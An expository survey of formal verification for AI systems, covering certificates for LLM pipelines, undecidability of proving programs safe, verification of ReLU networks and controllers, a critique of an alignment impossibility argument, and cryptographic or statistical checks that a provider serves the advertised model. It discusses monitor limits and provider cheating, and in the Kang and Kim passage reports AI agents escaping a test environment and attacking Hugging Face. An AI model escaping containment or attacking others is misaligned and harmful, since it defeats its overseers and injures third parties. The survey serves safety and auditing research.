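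### Certificates for language-model pipelines

Many AI products run a language model as one step among several. The system may retrieve documents, draft an answer, split it into claims, compare each claim with the documents and act on the result. Nobody can formally prove that the draft is true, but some of the surrounding steps are ordinary computation and can be proved correct. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) builds Lean certificates for these steps and lists the assumptions they rely on.

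Suppose a medical system recommends a drug and claims that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range, but the drug's label, which the system itself retrieved, contradicts this. If the system scores only how much support it found, the recommendation may still get 95%. In Koomullil's method, each claim is marked as supported, contradicted, both or neither. A gate blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight, and a Lean proof shows that the gate always does so. Another procedure can drop the offending claims and return the largest part of the answer that passes.

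The proof's premises are the marks assigned by the model that compares claims with documents. If that model marks a contradicted claim as supported, the gate lets the recommendation through with a valid certificate.

A second kind of certificate concerns small changes in the input, such as a rewording of the question. Each step may amplify a disturbance by up to some factor, its gain g, and each step's decision stays the same as long as the disturbance reaching it is smaller than a margin m. A disturbance in the original input then changes no decision if it is smaller than

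B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ · g₂ · … · gᵢ₋₁).

Suppose three steps have margins of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. Each step's limit is its margin divided by the product of the gains before it. The limits are therefore 0.10, 0.12/2 = 0.06 and 0.12/6 = 0.02, so the whole pipeline tolerates disturbances below 0.02. Lean has checked the two-step case, but the extension to any number of steps is so far only a specification.

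Five assumptions about models or data stay permanently outside the proofs:

- the rewordings used to test stability really have the same meaning
- the model correctly judges whether a document supports or contradicts a claim
- splitting an answer into claims preserves its content
- the confidence scores attached to reasoning steps are right
- repeated samples are independent and come from the same distribution

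Some certificates rest on cryptographic assumptions or on mathematical results that Koomullil has not yet proved in Lean. Of the 46 theorems and definitions he audited, 17 need no axioms. The other 29 use Lean's standard axioms, and some of them also rely on these cryptographic assumptions or mathematical results.

The first tests show how much depends on the unproved part. On questions that require combining several documents, the gate caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch as many contradictions. The result is good, but Koomullil had revised his hypotheses over several versions of the test before the final run, and inserted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones.

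In another test, an AI agent proposed actions on a set of files, and Lean checked each one against conditions that had to hold before and after it. The checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but Koomullil had aimed to block 95%. They blocked none of the legitimate deletions. The unsafe actions that got through met every condition he had written, so the log of those actions shows which conditions are missing.

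## Can a certificate show that a system will never do a given harmful thing?

Suppose a program controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank, which must never overflow. The tank starts at 50 litres with the valve open. An open valve lets in up to 15 litres a minute, and people may draw water at any time. At the end of each minute the program reads the level. It closes the valve for the next minute if the level is above 90 litres, and otherwise opens it.

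In a test at full flow with nobody drawing water, the readings are 65, 80 and 95. The valve then closes and the level stays at 95, so the test passes no matter how long it runs. But if someone draws 7 litres in the first minute, the readings are 58, 73 and 88, so the valve stays open and the next 15 litres take the level to 103.

That one run proves the program unsafe, because "the program can overflow the tank" is an existential claim and the run is its certificate. "The program never overflows the tank" is a universal claim about every pattern of use for any length of time, so passing tests can't prove it unless they cover every case.

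Kang and Kim build their November 2026 preprint on this difference. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has done the harmful thing. Anyone can test this by running P for s steps. P is safe if Viol(P, x, s) is false for every x and s, and unsafe otherwise. Provability, unlike safety, is existential, because a statement is provable if some proof passes the checker. An AI system that proposes candidates and keeps whatever passes can therefore help a mathematician find a proof or an attacker find an exploit, but a defender wants to know that no exploit exists. If the search finds nothing, the mathematician has only lost time, while the defender may go on to rely on an unsafe system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

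A list of passing runs proves safety if it covers every possible run. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to design protocols that let several computers agree on a value even if some crash while sending messages. A separate program tries every combination of crashes and starting values, and feeds any failure back into training. A protocol with no failures left is proved correct, but only for the number of computers tried. The largest case had four computers and up to three crashes. Checking cases one by one can't prove a protocol correct for every number of computers.

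### What a failed search proves

A model's failure to find a flaw does not show that none exists, even if the model is very good at finding flaws, because Kang and Kim's theorem about failed proof searches, mentioned earlier, also applies to searches for flaws.

Suppose a search takes a program P, has a model propose inputs and running times, and tries a limited number of them. It outputs "unsafe" if it sees a violation and "nothing found" otherwise. The model and the limit can be any computable functions, as long as the search always stops. The output "unsafe" is always right, but if the set of unsafe programs is undecidable, the search outputs "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

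To prove this, suppose the search missed only finitely many unsafe programs. We could list them in a table and write a new procedure that first looks P up in the table, outputs "unsafe" if P is there, and otherwise runs the search. This procedure always stops. It identifies every unsafe program, because each one is either in the table or caught by the search. It also classifies every safe program correctly, because the search never reports a violation that didn't happen. So it would decide which programs are unsafe, which is impossible if that set is undecidable.

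The proof requires only that the model be a program that always produces an output. Training the model on every known exploit may help it find more flaws within the limit, but the theorem still applies.

The undecidability comes from the halting problem. Given an unsafe program Q and any program e, we can write a new program that first simulates e and then runs Q. If simulating e does no harm and doesn't stop Q from doing harm afterwards, the new program is unsafe exactly when e halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is unsafe could therefore also tell whether any program halts.

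Most of this is classical. Turing proved the halting result in 1936, and Alonzo Church proved the corresponding result for provability the same year. Textbooks use the same construction with Q to prove Rice's theorem, that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. The table is also a standard device. Kang and Kim say that their note is based on known results, and its contribution is mainly to apply them to searches guided by a trained model.

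The theorem doesn't show how common the missed programs are. A search that missed one unsafe program in a billion would still miss infinitely many, and they might all be programs that nobody would write. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a program can reach. But 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so in practice a search leaves almost all of them untested.

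### Invariants

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. As with halting, the proof may be easy for some programs, and a developer can choose to write such a program. Some safe programs have no proof in a given system of axioms, and a search for a proof may never end. If the search succeeds, the proof is a finite certificate that the program will never do the harmful thing.

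The usual way to cover infinitely many runs is to find an *invariant*, a property of the program's state that meets three conditions:

1. It is true at the start.
2. If it is true before a step, it is true after the step.
3. Whenever it is true, the harmful thing has not happened.

Suppose we repair the tank program by having it close the valve above 80 litres instead of 90. An invariant that works is "the level is at most 95, and it is at most 80 whenever the valve is open". The more obvious candidate, "the level is at most 100", is too weak to meet the second condition. It allows a state that never arises, with the level at 100 and the valve open, from which the next reading could be 115.

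The tank starts at 50 litres with the valve open, so the property is true at the start. If the valve is open, the level is at most 80, so it can't pass 95 during the next minute. If the valve is closed, the level can't rise. In both cases the program opens the valve for the following minute only if the new reading is at most 80, so the property is still true. Since the tank holds 100 litres, the repaired program never lets it overflow, however long it runs and whatever people draw off. No such argument could work with the old limit of 90, because the level could reach 90 + 15 = 105 litres.

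An untrusted model can propose the invariant, because a checker only needs to confirm the three conditions. Kang and Kim point out that developers of verified software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, already prove programs correct this way.

### Trained networks

A person can read the tank program, but a neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Still, a network is a fixed computation, so one can ask whether any input in a given region makes it produce a forbidden output. Most work on this question concerns networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

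In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, for such networks and linear conditions on the output, deciding whether any input causes a forbidden output is NP-complete. If an input does, it serves as a short certificate, which anyone can check by running it through the network. Unless NP = coNP, some networks that never produce a forbidden output have no short certificate of that.

The following network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

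f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

We want to prove that f(x) is always below 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove this. An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so f(x) = x. A violation would need both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.5, which together give 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. The case where x is at most 0 works the same way.

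*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes certificates of this form for larger networks. The certificate is a tree of cases, and each final case has multipliers that combine its linear constraints into a contradiction, as in the linear programs described earlier. Each case is quick to check. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU unit. Recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

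Certificates are still worth producing because the tools that search for proofs can't be trusted on their own. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that even tools designed to be exact have bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker can exploit to get a false result. Researchers have proved a small checker correct instead of the tool, as they did for LEDA's matching program. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, which the checker can test without rounding.

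The benchmarks in an annual competition give an idea of the network sizes these tools attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmarks, and the table shows some of their networks.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 |
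| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and the tools did not solve all of them. The claims are also narrow. Each claim about the vision transformers is that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 never alters the label of one particular image. Some claims about VGG-16 cover changes to only a single pixel. Even a small language model with 7 billion parameters is about fifty times the size of VGG-16.

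The competition's scoring treats existential and universal claims differently. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it; otherwise the "safe" verdict stands. So a tool can report "safe" without a proof and lose nothing unless a rival finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports "safe" after sampling inputs, and its developer calls those verdicts high-confidence but unsound.

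Proving safety also tends to take longer than finding a violation. For image-generating networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), most tools that found a violation did so within about five seconds, but proofs that none existed often took more than 20 seconds, and some took more than 100.

Researchers can prove much more about a network they have designed to be provable. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a small network layer to answer questions such as "is X an ancestor of Y?" from a list of family statements. The layer passes only yes-or-no bits from one round of computation to the next, so a trained layer amounts to a finite table. Two finite checks on its weights determine whether it is right for lists of every length. Mohsenvand trained the layers on lists of at most 16 statements. All 23 layers that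 learned the task passed the checks, which proves that they are correct at every length as long as nobody in the list is their own ancestor. Lean also checked the proof for nine of them. A separate language model with 7 billion parameters reads the sentences, and the proof assumes it reads them correctly.

### Certificates for controllers

Engineers also use invariants for machines that move continuously, such as drones. A *barrier function* B assigns a number to each state of the machine. B must be at least 0 in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and increasing as the machine moves wherever B equals 0. The machine then can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to fall through 0 on the way.

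A *Lyapunov function* V certifies that a machine settles at a resting point. V is 0 at that point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the machine moves. For example, if x changes at the rate −x, then V = x² changes at the rate −2x², which is negative except at x = 0.

It can be hard to find such functions, so Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, propose them. In one of their examples, the state is a pair (x, y) that changes at the rates

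x′ = y + u and y′ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v.

The controller chooses u and v, which must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the controller u = −x/(1 + x²), v = −y/(1 + y²) and the barrier function B = 1 − x² − y². This leaves four conditions to prove:

1. The controls stay within their limits. They do, because x/(1 + x²) always lies between −½ and ½.
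2. B is at least 0 in every starting state. It is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.
3. B is negative in every unsafe state. Every unsafe point is more than 1.8 from the origin, and B is negative beyond a distance of 1.
4. B is increasing wherever it equals 0, which is on the circle x² + y² = 1.

For the fourth condition, the rate of change of B is

2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (0.2x² − 1.4)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y².

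On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative. B therefore increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

The barrier function fits on one line, but each condition must hold for infinitely many states and needs its own proof. LLM2Cert first tests the conditions on sample states. It then sends most of them to *SMT solvers*, programs that look for numbers satisfying a set of formulas. If a solver shows that no counterexample exists, the condition is proved. If the solver finds a counterexample, the language model uses it to propose a better function. In the example, solvers settled the first three conditions, but the only one that could handle the fourth ran out of time. The language model then wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt. The model can't weaken a condition to make it easier to prove, because the statements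 are fixed before it starts on the proofs.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 systems and obtained verified certificates for 81. The model's first proposals, without feedback, were enough for 63. The method verified 57 systems with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. The solvers were fast but worked poorly on functions such as cosines, where Lean did better.

Between them, five earlier methods could be applied to 51 of the systems. They certified 19 by their own standards, which sometimes allow small numerical errors or leave out states near the resting point. Only 11 of those certificates passed a strict check, while LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51 systems. An earlier method had certified two of the systems LLM2Cert missed, though only by that method's own standards. Cao and colleagues compiled the benchmark themselves, and it covers only systems without random disturbances.

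An auditor of these certificates has to trust an SMT solver as well as Lean, because 253 of the 296 conditions for the 81 verified systems depend on the solver's result.

### An impossibility argument about alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned if it has to behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. An alignment objective gives each system a score between 0 and 1, and a system counts as aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ for some tolerance δ. A verifier receives the system and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, complete if it passes every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal claims that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

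Agarwal assumes that the possible systems include ReLU networks as deep and wide as needed. Agarwal also assumes that, for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them but have different alignment scores.

The argument has two parts. First, a verifier that was sound, complete and tractable would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P and NP differ. Second, a tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs. On those inputs some misaligned system behaves exactly like an aligned one, so a sound verifier has to reject both and is incomplete. (This needs the two scores to fall on opposite sides of 1 − δ, which is slightly more than Agarwal assumes.)

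Agarwal's own example shows a flaw in the second part. A system with one parameter θ takes a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two values, so an auditor who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and the time limit depends on the size of the system's parameters. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast. The second part therefore applies only to auditors who can run a system but can't look inside it.

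Agarwal also reports an experiment as confirmation. A network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units had learned to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The quick method of working out ranges proved this for up to 49% of that region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. But this method works from the network's weights rather than by trying inputs, and it becomes inconclusive because its ranges are too loose, as in the example with two units. The 32 units divide the region into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an exact tool could quickly settle the question for the whole region.

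The first part of the argument is stronger, but Agarwal overstates it by applying it to every non-trivial property. For example, "the network outputs 1 when its input is 0" is non-trivial because it is true of some networks and false of others, yet it can be checked with a single run. Agarwal also uses Rice's theorem to argue that alignment is undecidable for architectures that can simulate any program, but concedes that deployed language models are not strictly in that class because their context and precision are limited.

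The verifier in these theorems also has to work without a certificate. A developer who can supply a certificate needs only one network with a short proof of safety, even if other safe networks have no short proof.

An auditor who can only try inputs still can't prove a universal claim about a system unless they can try every input. A more basic obstacle is that nobody has written down a mathematical definition of alignment for the verifier to use, whereas the tank needed only a limit of 100 litres. Agarwal's framework takes such a definition as given.

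Agarwal describes three weaker guarantees. An auditor can verify small components exactly, accepting long running times. They can prove a property for a limited range of inputs, using a verifier that sometimes gives no answer. Or they can estimate the failure rate by testing random inputs. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on inputs of that kind is below 0.1%. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses, and more if the inputs change.

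### From the model to the world

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees anything about a deployed system. The proof checker must be sound, the axioms must be consistent, the formal definition of harm must match what people mean by it, and the mathematical model must match the real system. Mathematicians also depend on the first three, and bugs in Lean's kernel have shown that a proof checker can be unsound.

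The axioms only need to be consistent for a safety proof to hold, because any violation would happen within a finite number of steps. Suppose the axioms proved a program safe, but some run of it did harm. The run up to that point would be a finite calculation, so the axioms could also prove that the harm occurs. They would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't, so they would be inconsistent.

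No proof can establish the fourth condition, because it is a claim about the physical world. The proof for the tank assumes that at most 15 litres come in each minute. If a plumber fits a wider pipe that delivers 25, the level can go from 80 to 105 and the tank overflows, although the proof is still valid. A stuck level sensor or a leaking valve could also cause an overflow. A developer can allow for some of these problems by proving the program safe under weaker assumptions. With a limit of 75 litres instead of 80, the tank would not overflow even with the wider pipe, but it would usually hold less water.

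Two of the 2025 competition's benchmarks show how large the gap can be for learned systems. The drone controller's stability certificate applies to a simulated drone whose motion is computed by another small neural network, trained to approximate the real physics. In the other benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. To make verification feasible, researchers attached the controller to a network that generates runway images, so a proof covers only the images this network can produce, not everything a real camera might record.

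For software, the gap is often an incomplete list of the ways in and out of the system. A developer can run a program inside a monitor that blocks forbidden actions instead of proving the program safe. Kang and Kim point out that this replaces a universal claim about the program with one about the monitor, namely that every route out of the system passes through it. A proof about the monitor can't reveal a route that is missing from the proof's model of the system.

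Even the network may differ from its mathematical model. A certificate made of exact fractions describes a network that calculates without rounding, but real chips round at almost every step. The proof applies only to the exact weights it was written for, so it doesn't cover the network being run if the operator compresses it to save memory or switches to a different one.

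## What do proofs about the model establish?

A safety proof for a network covers only one exact set of weights, but most users of a language model never see its weights. They send a question to a company's server and get text back. An auditor might want to establish any of three claims about that text:

- The answer is correct.
- The answer came from model M.
- Model M is accurate, meaning that it is usually right on questions of a certain kind.

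Most of the certificates described so far concern the first claim. The other two need different evidence, and neither implies the first.

Providers sometimes run something other than the model they advertise, often by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. When several companies served the open model Kimi K2, some of their versions reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference copy on a rough measure of tool use. At Anthropic, a bug kept the servers from choosing the most likely tokens, and nobody noticed for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. A provider could also deliberately serve a smaller or compressed model to save money.

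### Turning a forward pass into arithmetic

A *forward pass* is one run of a network on an input. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the output is a score, called a *logit*, for each token that could come next. A *proof of inference* is evidence that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. With cryptography, a provider can give this evidence even to an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights:

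1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that fits only those weights, unless someone breaks a cryptographic assumption.
2. It converts all weights and intermediate values into whole numbers modulo a large prime. Suppose a unit has weights 0.25 and −0.50 and inputs 1.20 and 0.40, so its sum is 0.10. At a scale of 100, the calculation becomes 25·120 − 50·40 = 1000, which stands for 0.1000.
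3. Most of the work in a forward pass is multiplying matrices, and each entry of a product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol can therefore reduce a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about a few values of the polynomials that encode the matrices.
4. Some steps, such as exponentials, don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.
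5. Further equations state that each layer starts from the values with which the previous layer ended.

The resulting claim is that there exist weights matching the published fingerprint, and intermediate values satisfying every equation, that lead from this input to this output. These weights and values are the certificate, but instead of sending them, the provider sends a much shorter proof that it has them. If the proof reveals nothing else about them, cryptographers call it *zero-knowledge*. The provider can replace the verifier's random numbers with a scrambled digest (a *hash*) of its own messages so far, so the whole exchange becomes one file that anyone can check later. As with Kilian and Micali's method, soundness then holds only against cheaters with limited computing power.

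In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues used sumcheck and lookup tables in this way to build zkLLM, which can handle models with 13 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a different proof system and proves each layer separately, so that many processors can share the work. The proofs for neighbouring layers share a commitment to the values that pass between them. Without that link, a provider could run layer 4 correctly, throw away the result and start layer 5 from made-up values. Wang puts the chance of successfully forging the linked proofs at about 3 in 10³⁷, assuming the cryptography holds.

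NanoZK's tables have 65,536 entries each, so the values of functions such as the exponential are slightly rounded. In tests with three small models, Wang found that this made no measurable difference to how well they predicted text. Still, the proof concerns the rounded whole-number version of the model. If a provider ran the usual floating-point version for its customers and later proved the whole-number version, the two might occasionally choose different tokens.

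### What a full proof costs

Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM takes 986 seconds to commit to the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. They also repeat an estimate, probably far too high, that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. The estimate includes a new commitment for every token, although the weights don't change, and a separate proof for each token, although a single forward pass over the finished text gives the logits at every position. Even so, proving one forward pass takes 13 minutes, while running it normally takes a fraction of a second.

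NanoZK's figures are for much smaller models. The two main parts of a transformer layer are *attention*, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. Proving the feed-forward part took 6.3 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving attention took 0.9 seconds for a model of width 16 and 184 seconds for one of width 256. Wang measured whole layers only up to width 128. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 768. Wang projects that proving it would take about 68 seconds per layer on a graphics processor, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence.

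For the same model, Wang projects that checking would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 processor threads. Proving a layer's feed-forward part takes about 26 times as long as computing it, so the computation itself takes only about a quarter of a second. An auditor who had the weights would do better to run the model again, so NanoZK is useful mainly when the provider keeps its weights secret.

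### Checking a few random paths

Most of the cost comes from proving every step. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a random sample instead. Their provider commits to the weights and to the *trace*, the list of every unit's value during the forward pass. The auditor then follows a path backwards through the network:

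1. Pick a random unit in the output layer.
2. Request its value, the values of all the units that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
3. Recompute the unit's value from these numbers, and reject if it doesn't match.
4. Move to a random one of the units that feed into it, and repeat until the path reaches the input.

Suppose a network has 100 layers of 4,096 units each, and every unit is connected to the whole layer before it. The network has about 1.7 billion weights, but one path uses only about 410,000 of them.

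Anchuri and colleagues found that checking scattered units, though simpler, works badly. When they compared the traces of two different models, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would pass. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

The provider only has to open a few entries of its commitment, so proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The proofs are moderately larger than those of full cryptographic systems, and they aren't zero-knowledge, because the auditor sees some of the weights and values.

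The guarantee is also weaker. It covers a provider that substitutes a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the right one, and it rests on experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B. It may not cover light compression that hardly changes the outputs. A more determined cheat could run the right model and then try to adjust the trace so that it leads to a false output while most paths still pass. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of doing this without success, but they only conjecture that it is hard in general. If a forged trace failed on a tenth of all paths, checking one path would catch it 10% of the time and checking 50 would catch it more than 99% of the time, but nobody has proved that every forgery must fail on that many.

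### Why running the model again gives a different answer

An auditor who has the weights can recompute the answer instead of checking a proof, but two honest runs of the same model on the same input often differ.

Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. On a server, the order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests the chip is processing at the same time. When two tokens have almost the same score, these small differences can lead one run to pick the first and another to pick the second, and the texts diverge from there. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered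 the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though its software always chose the highest-scoring token.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes much of this variation, if the chip and program stay the same. An auditor with an identical setup could then require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR ("divergence from reference") for the more common case where the setups differ.

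Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way many servers pick tokens at random. The server draws a random number g for each token from a seed, multiplies it by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest value of

z = logit + T · g.

An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce every g exactly, so only the logits can differ. The auditor runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates how far the z of the provider's token is below the highest z at each position.

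Suppose that at one position the auditor gets z = 5.10 for "cat", 5.09 for "dog" and 2.30 for "fish". If the provider's text has "cat" there, the gap is 0. If it has "dog", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "fish", the gap is 2.80, which is too large to be due to rounding. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on various machines.

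More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. When the provider had compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4, the auditor could distinguish the compressed model from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens. Detection took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the provider changed only the model's record of earlier tokens, storing it in 8 bits, because a slightly altered model still produces the same token most of the time.

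The known seed also makes the test hard to fool. A simpler test measures only how probable the provider's tokens are on average under the right model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until the average matched, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the network's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could write any text, such as an advertisement, run the right model over it, and send matching fingerprints. NanoZK has a similar gap because its proof ends with the logits, before a token is sampled. Unless the auditor also controls the random numbers, the provider can keep sampling until it gets a token it wants.

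Users of DiFR must decide what counts as the same model. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second widely used program for running it differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit version did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison, but they say users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. The smallest deviations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, were also hard to detect for this model when the honest runs came from different chips, at least when the gaps were simply averaged.

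The table compares the four approaches. The zkLLM and NanoZK times are for one forward pass.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | What a cheating provider could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s, plus 986 s once per model | A few seconds | 126 KB for a model the size of GPT-2 | Commit to a worse model than the one it advertises |
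| NanoZK | 124 million (projected) | 14 min, or about 2 min on 12 graphics processors | 6 min, or 30 s with 12 threads | About 83 KB | The same, or redraw random tokens until one suits it |
| Random paths | 7 billion | Milliseconds | Grows with the number of paths | Moderately larger than full cryptographic proofs | Use a very similar model, or forge a trace that passes on most paths |
| Token-DiFR | 8–30 billion | None | One forward pass over the finished text | None beyond the text and the seed | Cheat on a few answers, or stay within the range of rounding noise |

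If the weights are public, an auditor can prevent the cheating listed for zkLLM by computing the fingerprint independently. If they are secret, the fingerprint only guarantees that the provider uses the same weights every time. The last row's weakness comes from averaging, because a provider that used a compressed model for one answer in a hundred would barely change the average over a large batch.

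Token-DiFR requires access to the weights, so outsiders can use it only for open models. They can already do so at temperature 0, where no seed is needed because sampling isn't random. But a dishonest provider could then run the right model only for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for all others. To make ordinary requests checkable, the provider has to disclose how it draws the random numbers and let users set the seed.

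### A valid proof of a false answer

A valid proof of inference can accompany a false answer. Suppose a model outputs 9 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The provider can prove with overwhelming certainty that this model, with these weights, produced the 9, even though the correct answer is 18. Two whole numbers would have been enough to check the answer, whereas a cryptographic proof of the entire forward pass can't show whether it is correct.

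Proofs of inference matter more for questions whose answers have no certificate. If a model is right on 95% of some kind of question, a user can rely on that figure only if the answer came from that model and there is evidence for the figure.

### Proofs about training

One way to show that a model is sound would be to prove that its developer trained it properly, on stated data with a stated method. Proving training takes much more computation than proving inference, because training repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update many thousands of times. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters.

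The name zkLLMPoT is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", but the system doesn't prove anything about the training process. It certifies the finished model's score on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, such as how well the model predicts the next token.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The developer computes the score and proves that the committed weights give that score on those texts.

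The order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. It doesn't help if the auditor picks texts from a public benchmark that the developer has already trained on, so the texts need to be new.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report the following costs:

- 138–206 seconds to commit to the weights, once per model
- 41–59 seconds to produce a proof
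- less than half a second to check it
- about 17–20 megabytes for the proof itself

Proving takes an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations, using made-up numbers of the right size, and part of it comes from fitted curves. Nobody has yet run a complete proof for a real model, so the actual time may be longer.

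An auditor also needs more than one text to judge a model. Estimating an error rate to within about three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 questions. If each question needed a separate proof, proving would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models, which may be acceptable for an audit done once per model.

The certificate establishes that one fixed set of weights, rounded to whole numbers, gets a certain score on certain texts. It doesn't cover the training data or any other texts. Liang and colleagues cite results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. Valid certificates would show an improvement on biomedical text and a decline on the original kind.

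The certificate also does not show that customers get the model that passed. A provider could use a fair model in the audit and a biased one in its service, which is called *fairwashing*. To rule this out, the provider also has to supply proofs of inference that refer to the same commitment.

### Is this the best model of its kind?

A test on random questions shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether another model of the same kind would do much better. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied how an auditor with little data could use an untrusted prover to check this. They called the problem *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning.

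Let H be a class of possible models, such as all networks with a certain layout, and let err(h) be the probability that model h is wrong on a random question. The auditor wants to accept h only if

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + ε,

where h* is the best model in H and ε is a tolerance. An honest prover must be able to convince the auditor with high probability. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the auditor must, with high probability, either reject or end up with a model that meets this condition.

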